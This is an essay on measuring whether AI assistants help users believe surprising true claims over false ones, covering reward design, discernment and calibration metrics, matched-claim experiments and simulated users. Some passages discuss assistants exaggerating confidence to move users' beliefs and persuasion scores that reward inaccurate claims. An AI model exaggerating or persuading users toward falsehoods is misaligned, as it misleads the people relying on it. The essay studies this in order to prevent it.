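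Varying the priors has a similar limit, since one statement can't correct several different mistakes. Varying them also helps only if the assistant can't see each user's prior, because otherwise it can tailor the exaggeration to each user. Wang's group of 30 listeners is the nearest test, but those listeners differed in how they understood words, not in what they thought possible. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors against neutral and stubborn jurors separately.

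Hiding information about the user from the assistant has a drawback, because people respond well to evidence that addresses their own reasons, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. An assistant that had already committed to the 8% figure could safely learn that the resident trusts the evening breeze, and then explain why the breeze may fail.

The developer still has to decide how to reward that explanation. Using a simulated listener that follows Bayes' rule and has the right prior would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because reporting the true ratio of 9,000 would bring the listener's belief to exactly 8%. But the listener would accept the ratio without any explanation, so the assistant would have no reason to mention the breeze.

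It might be better to reward the AI for how often doubtful readers give a true forecast a higher probability than a false one. Sounding surer about every forecast wouldn't change that ranking, but giving reasons readers can check would improve it if true forecasts passed the check more often than false ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured this but didn't use it as a reward. After training, their simulated listener ranked a right answer above a wrong one 74% of the time, up from 54%. None of these studies has tried it with readers who think the true answer is impossible.

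## Measuring whether users believe the right surprising claims

A developer who trains an assistant to raise users' belief in true forecasts more than in false ones still has to test with real people whether the training worked. The easiest measures to record are how far users move towards the assistant's view and how much they say they trust it, but both can rise while users' beliefs become less accurate.

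In their study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive set-ups would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average one. A developer who ranked assistants by persuasion alone would put the most persuasive set-ups first, even though 29.7% of the AI's checkable claims in them were inaccurate.

Trust ratings have a different weakness, which is that they barely distinguish a good adviser from a mediocre one. In their first experiment on bad advisers, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the AI's advice in real life. An AI that had been right in all four early conversations scored 4.1, and one that had been right in only two scored 3.9, even though participants had learned the right answer each time. Only the AI that was always wrong scored clearly lower, at 2.5.

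What people say about an AI's accuracy may not match how they use it either. When Kovach and colleagues told participants how accurate their face-judging AI was, participants' later estimates of how often its "over 21" messages were right rose by 5.8 points, but they changed their beliefs much as the other participants did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions and concluded that you can't tell from trust ratings whether people rely on an AI at the right times. A user can trust a system a lot just because it agrees with them.

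### Warranted trust, overtrust and undertrust

A better measure counts what users do when the AI contradicts them, separately for the cases where it is right and where it is wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The participants then saw an AI's prediction, which was right 73% of the time, and could change their answer. When the two disagreed, there were four possible results:

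| User's first answer | AI's answer | User switches | User stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Warranted trust | Undertrust |
| Right | Wrong | Overtrust | Justified resistance |

Participants switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Written explanations made people switch more often, but with them, participants who had no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

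These labels depend on hindsight, so they are unfair to people who reason well about unlikely events. A resident who disbelieves the forecast of 46°C because they give it an 8% chance will be labelled as undertrusting if the heat arrives. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal user who makes the best use of the same information. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the ideal user would follow the AI in 70 of them. Someone who follows it in 90 relies on it too much, and someone who follows it in 70 may still choose the wrong cases. The framework measures these two mistakes separately, by how much each reduces the person's payoff, so relying too much on an AI counts for little if the person's own judgement was just as good.

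### The gap between true and false claims

Tests can also record degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no answers. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment, the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones. They were writing about fake news, where many studies show people only false stories, so a warning that made people doubt everything would look like a success.

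People lean slightly towards doubt when judging news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but were a little better at recognising false stories as false than true ones as true.

But a discernment score alone may not show that users are dismissing claims that contradict their beliefs. In an experiment in *More than true or false*, people judged claims about disputed scientific topics. They accepted 80% of the true claims and 47% of the false ones when the claims fitted their beliefs, but only 62% and 31% when the claims contradicted them. The gap between true and false claims was almost the same, 33 points and 31, so conflict with their beliefs made people reject more claims of both kinds without making them much worse at telling the two apart. The experiment didn't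 involve an AI, so a tester who finds a 31-point gap can't assume that the assistant produced it.

### Distance from what the evidence warrants

To detect dismissal, the tester has to compare each user's posterior with the one that the evidence supports. If the likelihood ratio is known, the comparison can use the exponent k that described sceptical listeners in training:

k = log (new odds / old odds) / log (likelihood ratio)

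A k below 1 means dismissal, and a k above 1 means the user has moved too far. A resident who ends at 0.1% instead of 8% after the forecast of 46°C has a k of about 0.5, and one who ends at 50% has a k of about 1.26. The first resident's error would look small in percentage points, at about 8, even though that resident is underestimating the danger about eightyfold.

The average k can be misleading. If half the people in a group ignore the report and the other half count it double, the average is 1.

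When nobody knows the likelihood ratio, the tester can check calibration by taking all the claims to which users finally gave about a 10% chance and checking whether about one in ten is true. The tester also needs to measure the gap between users' confidence in true claims and in false ones, because in a test where half the claims are true, a user who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about which claims are true.

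### Two assistants with the same persuasion score

Suppose people give each of 200 surprising claims a 5% chance, and half of the claims are true. Two assistants then report that all 200 are true, and everybody responds in the same way:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims afterwards | 65% | 15% |
| Belief in false claims afterwards | 15% | 65% |
| Average rise in belief | 35 points | 35 points |
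| Gap between true and false | +50 points | −50 points |
| Brier score afterwards (0.45 before, lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The assistants are equally persuasive, but A's users end up much better informed than they were, while B's users would have been better off hearing nothing.

Real persuaders differ less than this, but the more persuasive one can still leave people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9%. They accepted 88.6% of Claude's true answers and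 45.7% of its false ones, a gap of 43 points. With human persuaders the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a gap of 50. Claude's advantage was mostly on the false answers. The researchers had assigned those answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Claude would have misled people through its own mistakes.

### The matched-claim test

A full test would use true and false claims that participants find equally unbelievable. It has five steps.

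**Prior probabilities.** Participants first give a probability for each surprising claim, with ordinary claims mixed in to make the purpose less obvious. A slider from 0 to 100 is too coarse for near-zero priors, so participants should be able to write "1 in" followed by any number. Asking for priors may change the result. Spillner and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer made them 18% less likely to switch, perhaps because they had become attached to it. A second group that skips this step would show how much asking changes the result.

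The tester pairs a true claim with a false one that the same participant considered equally unlikely, such as 1 in 1,000. Choosing claims that look equally strange to the tester isn't enough, because participants may already be able to tell some of the true ones from the false. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without training guessed correctly 59% of the time whether a finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study, and 67% when they knew how strong the original evidence was. Without matching, the assistant would get credit for this existing ability. A control group should also reconsider the claims without seeing the assistant's report, in case the true ones look better on a second reading.

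For each claim, participants read a randomly chosen version of the assistant's report. It gives the conclusion either alone or with a probability, and some versions add reasons or a check that participants can run. Ideally, the false reports are mistakes the assistant actually made, which the tester can collect by running it on thousands of questions with known answers. If the assistant were instead told to argue for a falsehood, its report might contain clues that an honest mistake wouldn't.

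**Record the posteriors.** Participants use the same scale as before, and a proper scoring rule sets their pay.

To test later trust, the same assistant makes new, ordinary claims, some of them false, and the tester records how far participants believe each one. The tester should do this before participants learn which surprising claims were true, and again afterwards. The first round measures how much trust the assistant loses by reporting a truth that still sounds false, and the second measures whether that trust returns. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

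### Where to find claims that are true and hard to believe

Recent events are the most natural source of surprising true claims. For a few hours on 3 January 2026, the claim that Venezuela's president had been captured was true, astonishing and unknown to most people. Less famous surprises stay usable for longer, if the tester asks participants whether they have heard of them. Prediction markets could supply false claims to pair with the true ones, since for every event that happened after traders gave it a 2% chance, many others with the same odds didn't happen. But participants can look up recent events, and testers must constantly find new ones.

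Scientific findings last longer. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The new results matched the original pattern for 151 findings, or 55%. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so bad luck rarely explains a failure. The true effect may still exist but be smaller or depend on circumstances. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the same programme examined how well people and machines can predict replications. Asking an AI for such predictions would show a tester its honest mistakes as well as its successes, as long as the model had no access to the results.

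The surprising findings a tester most wants will include a smaller share of true claims than other findings. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers who tested laypeople's predictions as saying that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate.

Mathematical claims are useful here because a proof settles the answer. The chance that two people share a birthday is just over 50% in a group of 23 and 17% in a group of 12, but someone new to the puzzle might find "over 50%" equally absurd for both groups. Many people already know the 23-person result, so the tester would need less famous examples. Research results such as the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suit only specialists, because other people have no prior expectation worth measuring.

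None of these sources is much like the forecast of 46°C. People may doubt an odd finding in psychology, but few would put its probability at 1 in 100,000. Old forecasts of record-breaking weather would be closer, with the dates removed and both true and false alarms included. Residents of the towns in those forecasts would have to judge them, since only they have the worldview that makes the forecast seem impossible.

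### How the share of true claims changes the right answer

Testers prefer equal numbers of true and false claims because that split gives the most information for a given budget. But it also changes what participants ought to believe. In the ten million imaginary weeks, 90 of the assistant's 1,090 unchecked forecasts of 46°C were true, so the resident should give such a forecast about an 8% chance of being true. If a tester picks 90 true forecasts and 90 false ones, the correct figure within the test is 50%, and a participant who still answers 8% will seem too sceptical even though 8% is correct outside the test.

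The results of a balanced test can also look far too good. Suppose users accept 80% of the true forecasts and 20% of the false ones. In the balanced test, 80% of the forecasts they accept are true. Among the 1,090 real forecasts, they would accept 72 true ones and 200 false ones, so 26% of those they accepted would be true. To bring that above half, they would have to reject at least 93% of the false forecasts.

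A tester can correct for this by recalculating the results with the real proportions, as here, but this assumes people would respond the same way to a realistic mix. They may not, since participants who discover that half the strange claims are true have good reason to accept more of them. A smaller group should therefore see about one true claim for every eleven false ones. Guay and colleagues add that researchers should decide before the experiment how to weigh believing a true claim against believing a false one. For deadly heat, missing a true warning is much worse than preparing for a false one.

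Some well-known experiments test mostly false claims. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching model label the conspiracy theories in their first experiment, and it judged 70% of them false or mostly false and only 7.5% plausible or mostly true. The AI in the experiment argued against all of them. An assistant that called every surprising idea false would have done well there, but it would not help a user who needs to hear about a surprising truth.

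### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that an assistant makes a certain kind of false report in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such report in n independent cases would be:

0.999ⁿ

If the true rate of false reports is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n cases falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A tester who sees no false reports in that many cases can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This gives the rule of thumb that n cases without a false report rule out rates above about 3 in n. A run of 100 such cases rules out only rates above about 3%. If one false report turns up, the tester needs about 4,750 cases to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

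The cases have to be independent. Forecasts for 3,000 towns during one heatwave could all fail for the same reason, and if 100 people each judge the same 30 claims, the resulting 3,000 judgments aren't 3,000 independent tests.

Most of these cases don't need human participants. The tester can count the assistant's false reports by running it on old data, then use participants only to learn how users respond to the reports. About 400 independent answers are enough to estimate the share of users who accept a false report to within 5 percentage points. A developer who wants to promise that almost no user will accept one needs a larger sample. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 users do so takes 3,000 participants, and none of them can accept a false report.

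### Telling participants the truth afterwards

Unless someone corrects them, participants will leave the study believing some of the false claims and disbelieving some of the true ones. At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, and gave each person a full list of the questions with the right answers.

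For claims that seem impossible, one list may not be enough. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* describes an experiment in which people learned whether statements were true or false and later tried to recall which were which. When they had to guess, they tended to guess "false" for implausible statements. A participant could therefore learn that the assistant was right about something incredible, and a month later remember it as one of the assistant's mistakes. The tester should explain why each true claim is true, ask again some weeks later, and correct anyone who now remembers a true claim as false.

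Warning participants to obtain honest consent may also make these experiments understate overtrust. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the study involved some deception and that the adviser might be wrong, and Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might not be helpful. People who have just read such a warning are probably more suspicious than someone asking about the weather at home. Using the assistant's own mistakes would at least remove the need to tell an AI to lie.

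### Simulated users

Since all this is slow and expensive, testers would like to replace the participants with language models. The most relevant attempt is by Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked people how much they agreed with a statement, such as that social media are making people stupid, and asked again after each message from GPT-5. People fell into two groups of similar size. One group hardly changed their answers, while the other changed them a lot early in the conversation and then went partly back. A tester who asked only at the beginning and end would have missed that partial return.

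The researchers then built a simulated person with a small network of connected beliefs, in which three or four beliefs support a typical statement. A language model splits each incoming message into claims, a program adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. The network is a crude version of a worldview. Another model rated the simulated person's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model simulating a person.

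One persuader just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" in every message. This shifted the ordinary simulation's belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition took its belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 barely changed it. A developer who tested an assistant on such a simulated user would conclude that repeating an unbelievable result is the best way to report it. Among six persuaders, including several leading models, the repeater ranked second with the ordinary simulation and last with the belief network.

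Even the belief network can't yet replace people. When Moore and colleagues used it to predict individuals' final opinions, its average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary simulation's 0.145. The statements were also matters of opinion, so nobody could check whether either simulation believed true claims more than false ones. A language model trained on text about a replication can still play a user who finds the result incredible, but its "change of mind" may depend on that training.

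Simulations also have trouble with simpler behaviour. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examines whether simulations reproduce the range of real users, and cites earlier work in which simulations hid differences between demographic groups. That range matters here because the people who dismiss a true warning may be a minority, which an average would hide. For now, simulated users are useful for discarding bad wordings before real people judge the rest.

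### The closest existing tests

Several recent benchmarks include parts of the matched-claim test. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) has the best scale of strangeness, with 540 claims at four levels of plausibility, but it studies how false beliefs spread among AI agents, not what people believe. *BayesBench* (2026) tracks beliefs over many turns as evidence comes in, but they are the model's beliefs, not a human user's. In one version, a second copy of the model plays the user and describes a quarrel one fact at a time.

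*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) compares real people with ideal Bayesian users, using an experiment in which groups judged news with the help of an AI label. The label was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. With impressions that weak, an ideal user would almost always follow the label, so the experiment can't show what people do when they have strong reasons to think the AI is wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded beliefs before and after an AI's answer and found that people switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases. Researchers would still have to separate warranted trust from overtrust in those switches to learn anything about accuracy.

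Jones and colleagues come closest to this test. They recorded participants' confidence before and after the AI's advice, used both true and false advice, and tested whether the AI's record affected later trust. But their participants were psychology students answering puzzles. In the experiment where participants were surest of their final answer, the AI always argued for a false claim at that point, so there was no equally unwelcome true claim for comparison. Adding one, and replacing the puzzles with claims that participants had given a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less, would provide most of the test.
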